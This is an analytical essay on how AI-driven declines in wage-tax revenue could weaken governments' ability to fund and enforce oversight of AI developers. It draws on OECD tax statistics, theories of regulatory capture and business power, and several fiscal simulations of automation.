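# Falling Wage-Tax Revenue and Governments' Capacity to Oversee Advanced AI

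## How governments live on taxed wages, and what overseeing AI developers takes

Governments in rich countries raise more money from people's earnings than from anything else. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do much of the work that people now do for pay, that revenue could shrink, or governments could come to rely on the companies that sell the AI. Those companies include the developers that train the most capable models, and governments have begun to regulate these developers. The question is whether a government in that position could still afford, staff and enforce its oversight of them. The answer lies partly in public finance, the study of how states raise and spend money, and partly in political science, where scholars have argued for half a century about how much power companies hold over the officials who regulate them.

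### Where tax revenue comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes a regular comparison of its members' taxes. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), members collected taxes worth 34.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on average in 2024, and the United States 25.6 percent. The mix in 2023, counting every level of government, looked like this:

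| Percent of all tax revenue, 2023 | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Value added tax | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Other taxes on consumption | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Social security contributions, paid by both workers and employers, come mostly out of pay. Personal income tax is harder to attribute to wages, because people also owe it on dividends, pensions and business profits. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) separated these sources for the first time, using figures from 29 countries. Personal income tax in those countries averaged 8.6 percent of GDP, of which 6.0 points came from employees' pay and only 0.5 from capital income. Social security contributions bring in 8.8 percent of GDP across the whole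 OECD. Income tax on employees' pay and social security contributions therefore total roughly 15 percent of GDP, or a little over two-fifths of all tax revenue. The total is rough because the two averages cover different sets of countries and the self-employed pay some of the contributions.

Personal income tax and social security contributions, the two largest rows of the table, bring in 63.5 percent of tax revenue in the United States, so at most that share comes from wages. American governments collect more than seven dollars from these two sources for every dollar of corporate income tax.

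Other countries are less directly exposed to a fall in wages. Chile gets 42 percent of its tax revenue from value added tax, a sales tax that businesses pay at each stage of production. In middle- and low-income countries, taxes on goods and services bring in more than half of tax revenue on average, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. But people do much of their shopping with their wages, so a fall in pay would reduce revenue from these taxes too.

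Taxes on wages had not begun to collapse by 2023. Between 2011 and 2023, income tax on employees' pay fell as a share of all personal income tax in 19 of the 29 countries, but it rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29. Past revenue figures do not yet support the forecast that AI will erode wage taxes.

### Five terms, and one piece of arithmetic

A tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. If a town taxes houses and half of them burn down, the base halves even though the tax rate stays the same.

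The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. A bakery that adds $100 of value to its flour and pays $60 in wages has a labor share of 60 percent.

An effective tax rate is the tax someone actually pays, divided by the income or spending that the government taxes. For example, in 2025, income tax and social security contributions, minus cash benefits, took 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single, childless worker on the average wage, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

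These three terms are enough to show why a falling labor share matters. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use a standard model in which output *Y* depends on capital *K* and labor *L*:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^α · *L*^(1−α)

Here *A* is productivity and α is the capital share. In a competitive market workers receive (1 − α)*Y*, so a tax on wages at rate τ raises τ(1 − α)*Y*. With a labor share of 60 percent and a tax rate of 35 percent, the government collects 21 percent of output. If the labor share falls to 30 percent, it collects 10.5 percent, and it would have to double the rate to 70 percent to collect 21 percent again, even if nobody worked less in response. As the capital share approaches one, the largest share of output that any wage tax can raise approaches zero.

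That result concerns shares of output. If AI doubled output while the labor share halved, the wage tax would raise as many dollars as before. Whether the government was effectively poorer would depend on what it had to buy. It might well be unable to afford AI specialists, whose salaries would probably rise with the revenue of the companies competing to hire them.

Economic rent is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource or a company in its present use. Korinek and Lockwood contrast it with the normal return, which is the minimum an investor requires, given the risk, to invest at all. If a company would have built a data center for a return of 8 percent but earns 20 percent, the extra 12 percentage points are rent, and a government could in principle tax them heavily without deterring the investment. In practice, it is hard to tell rent from luck. An investor who backs ten ventures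 and sees nine fail needs a very high return on the tenth, and a tax office that looks only at the tenth will mistake that return for rent.

Tax incidence describes who bears a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government. If a government charges a developer one dollar per unit of AI use and the developer raises its price by 70 cents, customers bear 70 cents of the tax. But the developer still pays the government the full dollar, and could stop paying by moving abroad. That matters more than incidence in judging how much the government depends on the developer.

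### What oversight needs

Fiscal capacity is a government's ability to raise the revenue it needs. Technical capacity is its ability to check what AI developers tell it, and this ability has four components.

An agency that oversees AI developers needs legal powers to demand documents and tests, fine companies, and stop releases. Without these powers, it sees only what companies volunteer. It also needs access to the models themselves, including unreleased versions, because testing the public product reveals little about a stronger system running in-house. It needs staff who can design tests and recognize suspicious results, but developers want to hire the same people. It also needs computing power, since testing a large model thoroughly means running it many thousands of times.

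An agency with all of this can still do nothing if it lacks the will to enforce, which money does not provide.

An American agency that employed a thousand specialists to oversee AI developers, at $500,000 each, would spend $500 million a year on payroll. Federal, state and local taxes in the United States total about $7.5 trillion a year, so the payroll would take less than one ten-thousandth of them, and a government that had lost half its revenue could still afford it. Computing power would add to the cost, but not enough to change this conclusion much. Small countries could afford less. In a large country, falling revenue seems unlikely to end oversight simply by making it unaffordable. Oversight is more likely to end indirectly, through a budget crisis in which every agency takes the same cut, pay rules that keep specialists out, or reluctance to upset the companies that still pay taxes.

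### Capture and dependence

Political scientists and economists have two different explanations for such reluctance, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

The more familiar explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator toward its own interest and away from the public's. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies want the state to use its coercive power to subsidize them, limit new rivals, curb substitute products and help fix prices. Established firms often prefer limits on new rivals to subsidies, which they would have to share with every newcomer.

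Stigler's main example was American trucking around 1930, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where rail hauls were long and trucks threatened the railroads less, and also where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people have used it for the idea ever since.

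It has stuck too easily, in the view of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler proposed to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects: find out who gained, and you know whom it was for. But every regulation moves money around, so somebody always gains. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a statement of what the public interest was, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
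- a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is strict because it requires intent. An industry can also profit from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that serves the public well. They accept that their test will miss some real cases. They apply it even to a letter that capture theorists often cite, in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president in 1892 to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view. The letter proves that Olney expected capture, but not that capture happened. Carpenter later suggested on ProMarket that one can often infer the public interest from the statute that the agency is supposed to carry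 out.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new agency, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, but they complain that critics too often treat it as a reason to abolish one.

The other explanation does not depend on lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that governments in market economies cannot order companies to invest or hire, only induce them to. *Politics is no Match for Business* (Blokland) quotes his conclusion that an official who understands this will favor business without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured". In a later article, Lindblom called the market a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes his argument: many reforms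 bring on their own punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy, and politicians who foresee this never propose them.

Lindblom had jobs and growth in mind, but revenue dependence works the same way. A government relies on a few payers whose loss would hurt its budget, so its officials hold back for fear of losing them. This is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry need not have intended or done anything. Rules on lobbying and on jobs for former officials may limit capture, but they would not reduce a treasury's reliance on three companies for a fifth of its income.

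In practice, Lindblom's mechanism and ordinary political pressure occur together. Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state of 2.5 million people. The plant was to start with 12,000 workers, and state ministers courted Elon Musk with evident delight. That looks like Lindblom's mechanism. Tesla also applied ordinary political pressure by complaining about German permit law in a position paper to a court. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* describes how lobbying can strengthen the mechanism by persuading officials to fear a loss of investment that they would not have expected on their own. But Brandenburg did not simply give way. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, and at the start of 2022 it was still waiting for its final building permit.

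Lindblom's critics, including the political scientist David Vogel, objected that the theory gave too much weight to structure. Lindblom himself acknowledged that governments hold things business needs, including legitimacy and control over policy, as Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* recounts. Which side needs the other more seems to depend on whether the business can leave. In the bank rescues of 2008, an American regulator could threaten a healthy bank into accepting government capital, but HSBC refused when the British government wanted it to do the same. The account on Good Authority attributes the difference to HSBC's position as a global bank, which made it less concerned about its future relations with British regulators. An AI developer that could move its models and taxable profits to another country would be in the same position as HSBC.

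### The worry in four links

The fear that falling wage taxes will weaken the oversight of AI joins these ideas in a chain:

1. AI lowers the total that people earn from work.
2. Tax revenue falls, or comes more and more from AI companies.
3. Governments that depend on those companies become reluctant to impose costs on them.
4. Governments also lack the means to check what the companies say.

Essays on the "intelligence curse" and "gradual disempowerment" extend the same reasoning to citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs.

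It is uncertain whether AI will displace workers on a large scale. Korinek and Lockwood note that many experts, though not all, predict it will, and that people may still want some goods and services to come from other people.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so income that moves from wages to profits is taxed at a lower rate. If an employer replaces the worker who costs $100,000 and yields $35,100 in tax with a $40,000 AI service, it keeps $60,000 as profit, on which a 20 percent tax raises $12,000. If the AI developer is foreign, the government may collect nothing on the other $40,000, leaving it with $23,100 less revenue. The example leaves out any new job the worker finds and any tax on dividends or spending, which would have to make up that difference.

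It also shows that revenue loss and dependence may affect different countries. A government whose companies buy AI from abroad loses revenue without coming to depend on a large taxpayer, and it may have little legal power over the developer. Dependence is a risk for the countries where the developers book their profits, above all the United States.

Relying on one company's taxes could even favor oversight, because it gives a government reason to inspect the company's books and to prevent an accident that might ruin the company. Whether officials see it that way probably depends on how far ahead they look.

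Even a government with ample revenue can lack the technical means to oversee AI developers. This makes dependence on those companies worse, because when a company warns that a safety rule will drive it out of the country, officials who cannot judge the cost of the rule have little to go on except the company's word.

No government has yet gone through all four steps, so the evidence must come from places that have gone through one or two. Oil states, Ireland and Loudoun County in Virginia are known for relying on a few large payers. The US Minerals Management Service collected money from oil companies while policing their safety. The British and American institutes that test AI models offer the most direct evidence on staff, money and access, and they work for governments that are still funded mainly by ordinary taxes.

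## What simulations say happens to tax revenue when AI replaces workers

Economists have simulated the first two links of this chain, falling earnings and falling tax revenue, and their results seem to conflict. One team finds US federal revenue "highly vulnerable" to AI that replaces workers. Another finds that AI would leave the federal government with much less debt than official forecasters expect. Both findings can be right, because the teams make different assumptions about jobs, prices and public spending, and they do not all measure the same thing.

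### The evidence so far

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* puts the American labor share at 57 percent in 2023, the bottom of the 57 to 64 percent range where it has mostly stayed since the 1950s. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that opposes rewriting the tax code in anticipation of AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labor share of companies worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. The labor share was therefore drifting down long before generative AI, and 2023 is too early to show much about AI's effect.

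In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios's report on the study, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the study identifies AI as a possible cause.

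That is weak evidence about AI. The figure of 1.5 million depends on how far one extends a pre-2020 trend line, and since then there has been a pandemic, a burst of office hiring and a steep rise in interest rates. The decline also began when few companies were making serious use of AI. It is hard to separate jobs that AI took over from jobs that employers cut for other reasons, because when a company doesn't hire someone, there is no worker to interview. The job count also doesn't measure tax revenue, since some of the people missing from offices presumably work elsewhere and pay tax there, though perhaps on lower wages.

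### How much federal revenue comes from work

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, attributes 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024 to taxes on labor income. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts the share at about three quarters, using 2023 data. A later RAND brief on the same line of research, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), puts it at two-thirds.

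The 84 percent figure adds up all individual and payroll taxes, so it includes income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Such income accounts for about nine of the 84 points if the three-quarters estimate is right, and about 17 if the two-thirds estimate is right. These two lower estimates probably differ in how they treat business owners' income. A dentist who owns a practice, for example, earns money partly by treating patients and partly from the equipment, and economists have to decide how to divide that income between labor and capital.

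Three quarters is a reasonable working figure, and 84 percent is best treated as an upper limit. Both are higher than the 63.5 percent that income tax and social security contributions bring in across all levels of American government, because states and localities rely more on sales and property taxes.

### RAND's four scenarios

Price and Suresh sort the possible futures into four scenarios, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the model. RAND's simulations cover a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labor and a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

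The transition is the more realistic of the two. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. These workers are in high tax brackets, so each lost job reduces tax revenue by more than average. Price and Suresh conclude that even if the displaced workers look for new jobs and find some with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. If they find none, they also spend less, and the businesses they used to buy from pay less tax.

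Under monopoly pricing, most of the pay that workers lose becomes business profit, which the government taxes at a lower rate. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

A crude calculation, much simpler than RAND's simulations, gives a sense of scale. Suppose the federal government collects $100, of which $75 comes from labor, and taxes profit at half the rate it taxes pay. If AI takes over a tenth of all paid work and every dollar of lost pay becomes profit, the government loses $7.50 in taxes on pay and gains $3.75 in taxes on profit, so revenue falls by about 4 percent. If AI takes over all paid work, revenue falls to $62.50. The loss in the first case would be larger if the displaced workers earned more than average, as Wenger expects.

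Profit is taxed at about half the rate of labor only if shareholders owe little tax after the company has paid its own. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists the top federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profit, and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and if its owner then realizes the remaining $79 as a gain and pays the top rate, the government collects another $18.80. The total is close to 40 percent, more than the top rate on wages. But the owner can postpone the second tax by not selling, and much capital is held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that owe little or none of it. RAND's comparison of corporate rates with labor rates therefore overstates the lost revenue for some shareholders and is about right for many others.

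### Why cheap AI can cost more revenue than expensive AI

The government would collect less tax when AI is cheap, even though cheap AI benefits everyone who buys it, because governments tax incomes and what buyers save from a lower price is not taxed as income.

Suppose an AI system that costs $5,000 a year to run can do the work of a lawyer who earns $100,000 a year reviewing contracts. If only one company sells such a system, it can charge almost as much as the lawyer did, say $100,000. It makes a profit of $95,000, and at a tax rate of 21 percent the government collects about $20,000. That is less than it collected from the lawyer's pay, once payroll taxes are included. Now suppose a dozen companies sell equally good AI. Competition pushes the price toward $5,000, nobody makes much profit, and the AI companies pay almost no tax. The law firm's profit may rise for a while, but then other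 firms using the same AI undercut it, and the saving goes to the clients.

Price and Suresh add that cheap AI could shrink companies' existing profits. If anyone can buy capable AI at the cost of running it, AI services with thin margins could undercut many existing businesses, and the government would lose the corporate tax those businesses pay. Prices across the economy might then fall, reducing federal revenue even if the country produced as much as before.

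How bad this would be depends on what the clients do with their savings. If they spend the $95,000 on restaurant meals and home repairs, it becomes taxable income for cooks and builders. RAND's pessimistic result requires total spending in dollars to fall, which a central bank would try to prevent. Price and Suresh themselves recommend stabilizing demand. Falling prices would also let each dollar of a smaller budget buy more. But the government would still owe the same number of dollars on its existing debt, so interest payments would leave less of its shrinking revenue for everything else.

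### A European model with public services in it

RAND's simulations concern revenue. Bastani and colleagues model both sides of the budget, for the 27 countries of the European Union. Their starting point is an equation for the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments. In slightly simplified notation, and with every term as a share of the economy's value added, it reads:

*b* = *E* − *t*ₗ·*L* − *t*ₖ·(1 − *L*) − *t*ᵪ·(1 − *E*) − *r*

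Here *b* is the deficit, *E* is spending on public services such as health care and education, and *L* is the labor share. The three *t* terms are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption, and *r* is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. The deficit is what the government spends on services minus what it raises from each tax base.

If a country taxes labor at 40 percent and capital at 20 percent, and labor receives 60 percent of national income, the country collects 24 percent of national income from labor and 8 percent from capital, for a total of 32 percent. If labor's share falls to 50 percent, it collects 20 percent from labor and 10 percent from capital, for a total of 30 percent. The loss of 2 percent of national income equals the ten-point shift in income multiplied by the 20-point gap between the tax rates. Bastani and colleagues call this the tax-base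 channel. If the two tax rates were equal, a fall in labor's share would not reduce revenue through this channel.

For the EU as a whole, they put the effective tax rate at 37 percent on labor and 19.6 percent on capital, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. In their main scenario, AI makes a further 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks worth automating, with an initial cost saving of 20 percent on each task. This lowers the labor share by about 4.5 percentage points, roughly as much as it fell at companies worldwide over four decades. The shift of income from labor to lower-taxed capital (the tax-base channel) widens the deficit by 0.79 percent of value added.

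The other way AI increases the deficit is by making public services more expensive. As AI makes the private sector more productive, wages rise across the economy, and hospitals and schools have to match them to keep their staff. Because they employ more people per euro spent, their costs rise faster than those of a bank or a factory. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the main scenario, it adds less than 0.1 percent of value added to the deficit, out of a total increase of 0.87 percent. The economy grows by about 12 percent in the same scenario.

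These results assume that the public wants more health care and education as it gets richer, and that the government provides them. If the government instead froze services at today's level, the deficit would shrink by 1.54 percent of value added. The government could expand services by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but the public would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

In simulations by Bastani and colleagues, the deficit increases slightly more when public services are automated at the same pace as the private sector than when they are not automated at all (0.92 versus 0.83 percent of value added). Automation makes the services cheaper to produce, but the extra income it generates goes entirely to capital, and demand for services grows along with the economy.

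The tax gap explains most of the difference between countries in how much the deficit grows. The gap is about 7 percentage points in Luxembourg and the Netherlands and 29 in Slovakia. The deficit grows by 0.41 percent of value added in Luxembourg and 1.43 percent in Slovakia.

Who owns the capital affects the deficit even more. The main scenario assigns all income from AI to residents of the country that uses it, which is a strange assumption for Europe, since Americans own many of the leading AI companies. Bastani and colleagues therefore also consider a case where foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. If a government taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 percent of value added, more than three times as much as before, and freezing public services no longer prevents the increase. The foreign owners pay no tax on their income and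 spend it abroad, so the government loses consumption tax too. If the government can instead tax capital where companies use it, the increase drops to 0.8 percent, or 0.2 percent with frozen services.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, simulating many individual households alongside a firm, a government and a foreign owner of AI. The foreign owner charges the country a license fee to use its models. Corporate taxes largely miss this fee, because the local company deducts it as a cost and the profit appears abroad. In most runs, Wossnig assumes the fee is about an eighth of output. Such a fee could create opposite problems for Britain and the United States. Britain would struggle to tax the income at all, while the United States could tax it but would have to decide how to share it.

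Several assumptions may make the European results too mild. Bastani and colleagues assume full employment, so AI shifts income to capital without putting anyone out of work. They also assume that companies can get as much capital as they want at a constant price, which is why wages rise. When they fix the amount of capital instead, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, but the deficit grows by only 0.47 percent of value added because the government can pay its nurses and teachers less. Their assumption that cash benefits such as pensions grow as fast as the economy works in the opposite direction. If governments tied benefits to prices, spending on them would fall by about 2 percent of value added, more than enough to cancel the main result.

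### Models in which AI helps the budget

Growth plays a larger role in the American studies that sound most hopeful. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale project that in a scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, higher than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so even in this optimistic scenario the shift toward capital costs the government about half of the extra revenue. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* quotes Iselin and Nunn's main findings.

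In the same projection, revenue would be higher in dollars than the CBO forecasts but lower as a share of GDP, by a little under half a percentage point. According to Axios, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year in the rapid scenario. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the CBO expects an average of 1.8 percent. Over four years, the faster growth would make the economy about 6 percent larger than in the CBO's forecast, while revenue would be only 3.3 percent larger. The extra $216 billion would cover only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the CBO expects in 2030.

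Inequality among workers has the opposite effect on revenue. Federal income tax takes a larger share of high salaries than of low ones, so revenue rises if AI raises the pay of people who already earn a lot. RAND is concerned about the reverse, that AI will replace the highest earners first. Revenue depends heavily on whether AI makes well-paid workers such as lawyers more productive or redundant, and nobody knows which will happen.

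Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, project federal debt over 30 years. They build on CBO projections that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. Their four scenarios differ in how much AI adds to yearly productivity growth, how many workers permanently lose their jobs, and who receives the extra income. The debt figures here come from Harvard GSAS's *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It*.

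| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effect of AI | none | none | – | 175 |
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion to income | about 135 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | Workers and owners in the top fifth | about 125 |
| 3. Some jobs disappear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | Workers and owners in the top fifth | about 125 |
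| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | about 125 |

Scenarios 1 and 2 have the same growth, so the ten-point difference in debt must come from the distribution of income, because richer people pay higher tax rates. In scenario 4, AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as in scenario 3, but debt ends up about the same, most likely because all the extra income goes to capital. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* says that if the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below its current share of GDP.

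Hardly any of the improvement comes from tax revenue, at least in scenario 1, which Dynan and colleagues break down. Debt ends up 39 points lower than in the CBO's forecast. Of those points, 2 come from higher revenue, 30 from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and 7 from the effect of faster growth and higher interest rates on existing debt. One reason spending grows more slowly is that Social Security raises existing retirees' pensions in line with prices, not wages, so in a boom those pensions shrink relative to everyone else's income.

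Dynan and colleagues doubt that this relief would arrive. For decades Congress has kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programs, roughly stable relative to GDP, and voters may not accept pensioners falling steadily further behind. Both here and in the European model, AI improves public finances only under the hidden condition that the public sector shrinks relative to the economy.

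That condition affects oversight because the spending that Congress sets each year, which pays for most federal agencies, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056 in scenario 1. Agencies would still have more money than today after inflation, because the economy would be much larger, but they would probably find it harder to match what AI companies pay specialists.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate how much of the budget gain from faster growth would remain if AI caused the growth. An ordinary once-in-a-generation productivity boom would cut the yearly federal deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. In an AI boom, five effects could together offset more than half of that gain. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, income might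 shift to capital, interest rates might rise, and an AI arms race might raise defense spending. The growth rate matters more than any other assumption in their model, and it is also the hardest to predict.

### ITIF's rebuttal and its yardstick

ITIF argues that the worry about the tax base is overblown. Its calculation starts from a year in which the labor share is 57 percent and the federal government collects $4.7 trillion, and assumes the economy then grows at its average rate of the past two decades. For revenue to drop below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to fall to 52 percent after one year, about 47 percent after two, or 21 percent after ten. Since the labor share has lost only about a tenth of a percentage point a year since the 1950s, ITIF considers such a collapse close to implausible.

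ITIF's arithmetic is sound, but its test for erosion is very lenient. It counts the tax base as eroded only when the government collects fewer dollars than in the first year, even though the economy, prices and the government's costs have all grown since. The model's growth rate of over 4 percent a year includes inflation, so part of the revenue that makes up for lost wage taxes comes only from higher prices.

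ITIF's first-year revenue figure, $4.7 trillion, is about 17 percent of GDP. ITIF applies an average tax rate of 17 percent to labor income, so each point by which the labor share falls costs the government 0.17 percent of GDP. By the tenth year, the labor share has fallen 36 points to 21 percent, and revenue has fallen to about 11 percent of GDP. ITIF would say that erosion had begun only at that point, when revenue as a share of GDP had already fallen by more than a third.

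In a milder case, the labor share falls by ten points over the ten years, to 47 percent. The government would collect about $6.6 trillion in the tenth year, well above the original $4.7 trillion, so ITIF's test would show no erosion. But that is about a tenth less than the roughly $7.3 trillion it would have collected with a stable labor share.

ITIF's model overstates the problem in one respect. It treats lost wages as leaving the tax base entirely, but some of that income would become profit, which the government would tax. If profit were taxed at half the rate of wages, the missing tenth would shrink to a twentieth. Correcting the model in both directions leaves a moderate loss, smaller than RAND's warnings suggest but much larger than ITIF's headline suggests.

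ITIF's better argument is that machines have displaced workers many times, and most of those workers found other work. This argument depends on AI leaving enough tasks that people do better or more cheaply. History can't settle whether it will, because no earlier machine could learn both the old jobs and the new ones. But ITIF is right that slow change is much easier to absorb. At the historical pace, a ten-point fall in the labor share would take a century.

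### The assumptions that drive the disagreement

The simple economy with a 40 percent tax on labor and a 20 percent tax on capital can show how each assumption changes the result. Its output starts at 100 and its labor share at 60 percent.

| What AI does | Size of the economy | Tax revenue | Revenue as percent of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Labor share falls to 50 percent, no growth | 100 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
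| The same fall, and the economy grows by 12 percent | 112 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| The same fall and growth, but the added capital income goes abroad untaxed | 112 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| AI sold at cost: wages fall by 10, profits do not rise, prices drop | 90 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

With 12 percent growth, the government collects more money than before but a smaller share of the economy. ITIF would count this as good news, while Bastani and colleagues would count the same result as a wider deficit. In the main European scenario, too, labor and capital tax receipts rise by between 9 and 10 percent while the economy grows by about 12 percent.

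In the cheap-AI row, revenue falls further than in any other, but it barely changes as a share of the economy because the economy also shrinks in dollars. The share alone would not show the difficulty that a government with large debts would face.

The table leaves out unemployment, which is where RAND's scenarios differ most from the rest. Dynan and colleagues assume that output holds up even when jobs disappear, because the remaining workers or additional machines make up for the lost labor. In RAND's more pessimistic scenarios, people who lose their jobs also stop spending. Neither assumption has much evidence yet. A fast transition would probably look more like RAND's pessimistic scenarios, since workers need time to retrain and governments need time to change their taxes.

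The price of AI also helps determine whether lost revenue makes governments dependent on AI companies. In the rough calculation from RAND's premises, monopoly pricing turned a tenth of all pay into profit, and the tax on that profit came to $3.75 out of $96.25 in federal revenue. If AI developers captured all of the profit, they would pay about 4 percent of federal revenue, or 60 percent after full displacement of workers. Both figures are upper limits because the companies that use AI would keep some of the profit. A government could survive losing 4 percent of its revenue, though its officials would notice the threat. If competition kept AI cheap, developers would pay very little tax, and the government would be poorer but less dependent on them.

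## Korinek and Lockwood's plan to tax consumption first and AI systems later

If taxes on pay bring in less, governments will need to tax something else, and what they choose will determine whose departure could reduce their revenue. Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments rely on consumption taxes while AI takes over paid work, and tax AI systems directly only if those systems come to own much of the economy.

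### Why governments tax work now

Economists who study optimal taxation look for taxes that raise money and reduce inequality with the least harm to the economy. Taxes do this harm by changing what people do. A tax on wages makes some people work less, and a tax on the return on savings makes people save less, which leaves the economy with fewer machines and buildings.

The damage from taxing savings grows over time. Someone who invests $1,000 at 5 percent has about $4,300 after 30 years. If the government takes 40 percent of the return every year, the investment grows at 3 percent and reaches about $2,400. The saver can buy 17 percent less after ten years and 44 percent less after 30. The tax works like a sales tax that rises the longer people wait to spend.

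In 1976 the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly broad conditions, a government that can tax earnings progressively gains nothing by also taxing savings, or by taxing yachts more heavily than food, because it can redistribute just as much, with less distortion of people's choices, by adjusting the tax on earnings. The standard advice is therefore to tax earnings and consumption, with similar rates for most goods, and to exempt the normal return on capital. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that some experts disagree. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, for example, would tax capital income, including the normal return.

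Korinek and Lockwood's own plan relies on the close relationship between consumption taxes and wage taxes. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, goods priced at $80 cost $100, so a worker who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, the same as under a 20 percent wage tax. The two taxes differ for people who already have wealth. A retiree with $500,000 in savings pays no wage tax, but a new 25 percent consumption tax reduces what those savings can buy by a fifth. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as taxing wages at *t*/(1 + *t*) and taxing existing wealth once at the same rate.

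A consumption tax acts partly as a one-time tax on existing wealth, collected gradually as people spend it. That one-time tax does not discourage saving, because people cannot go back and save less. Korinek and Lockwood reject an open levy on wealth as impractical, since owners would see it as expropriation and fear another levy.

### What changes when work matters less

Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output. Here α is again the capital share, and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to after-tax pay:

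maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46 percent of output when capital's share is 40 percent, 26 percent when it is 70 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 90 percent. Raising that last amount would take a wage tax rate of 95 percent.

If few people work, governments also have much less reason to keep taxes low. Today, high taxes on earnings or consumption discourage work because they reduce what an hour of work can buy. In the extreme case where output depends only on capital, a government could set a very high consumption tax, share the revenue equally and come close to equal consumption without discouraging saving.

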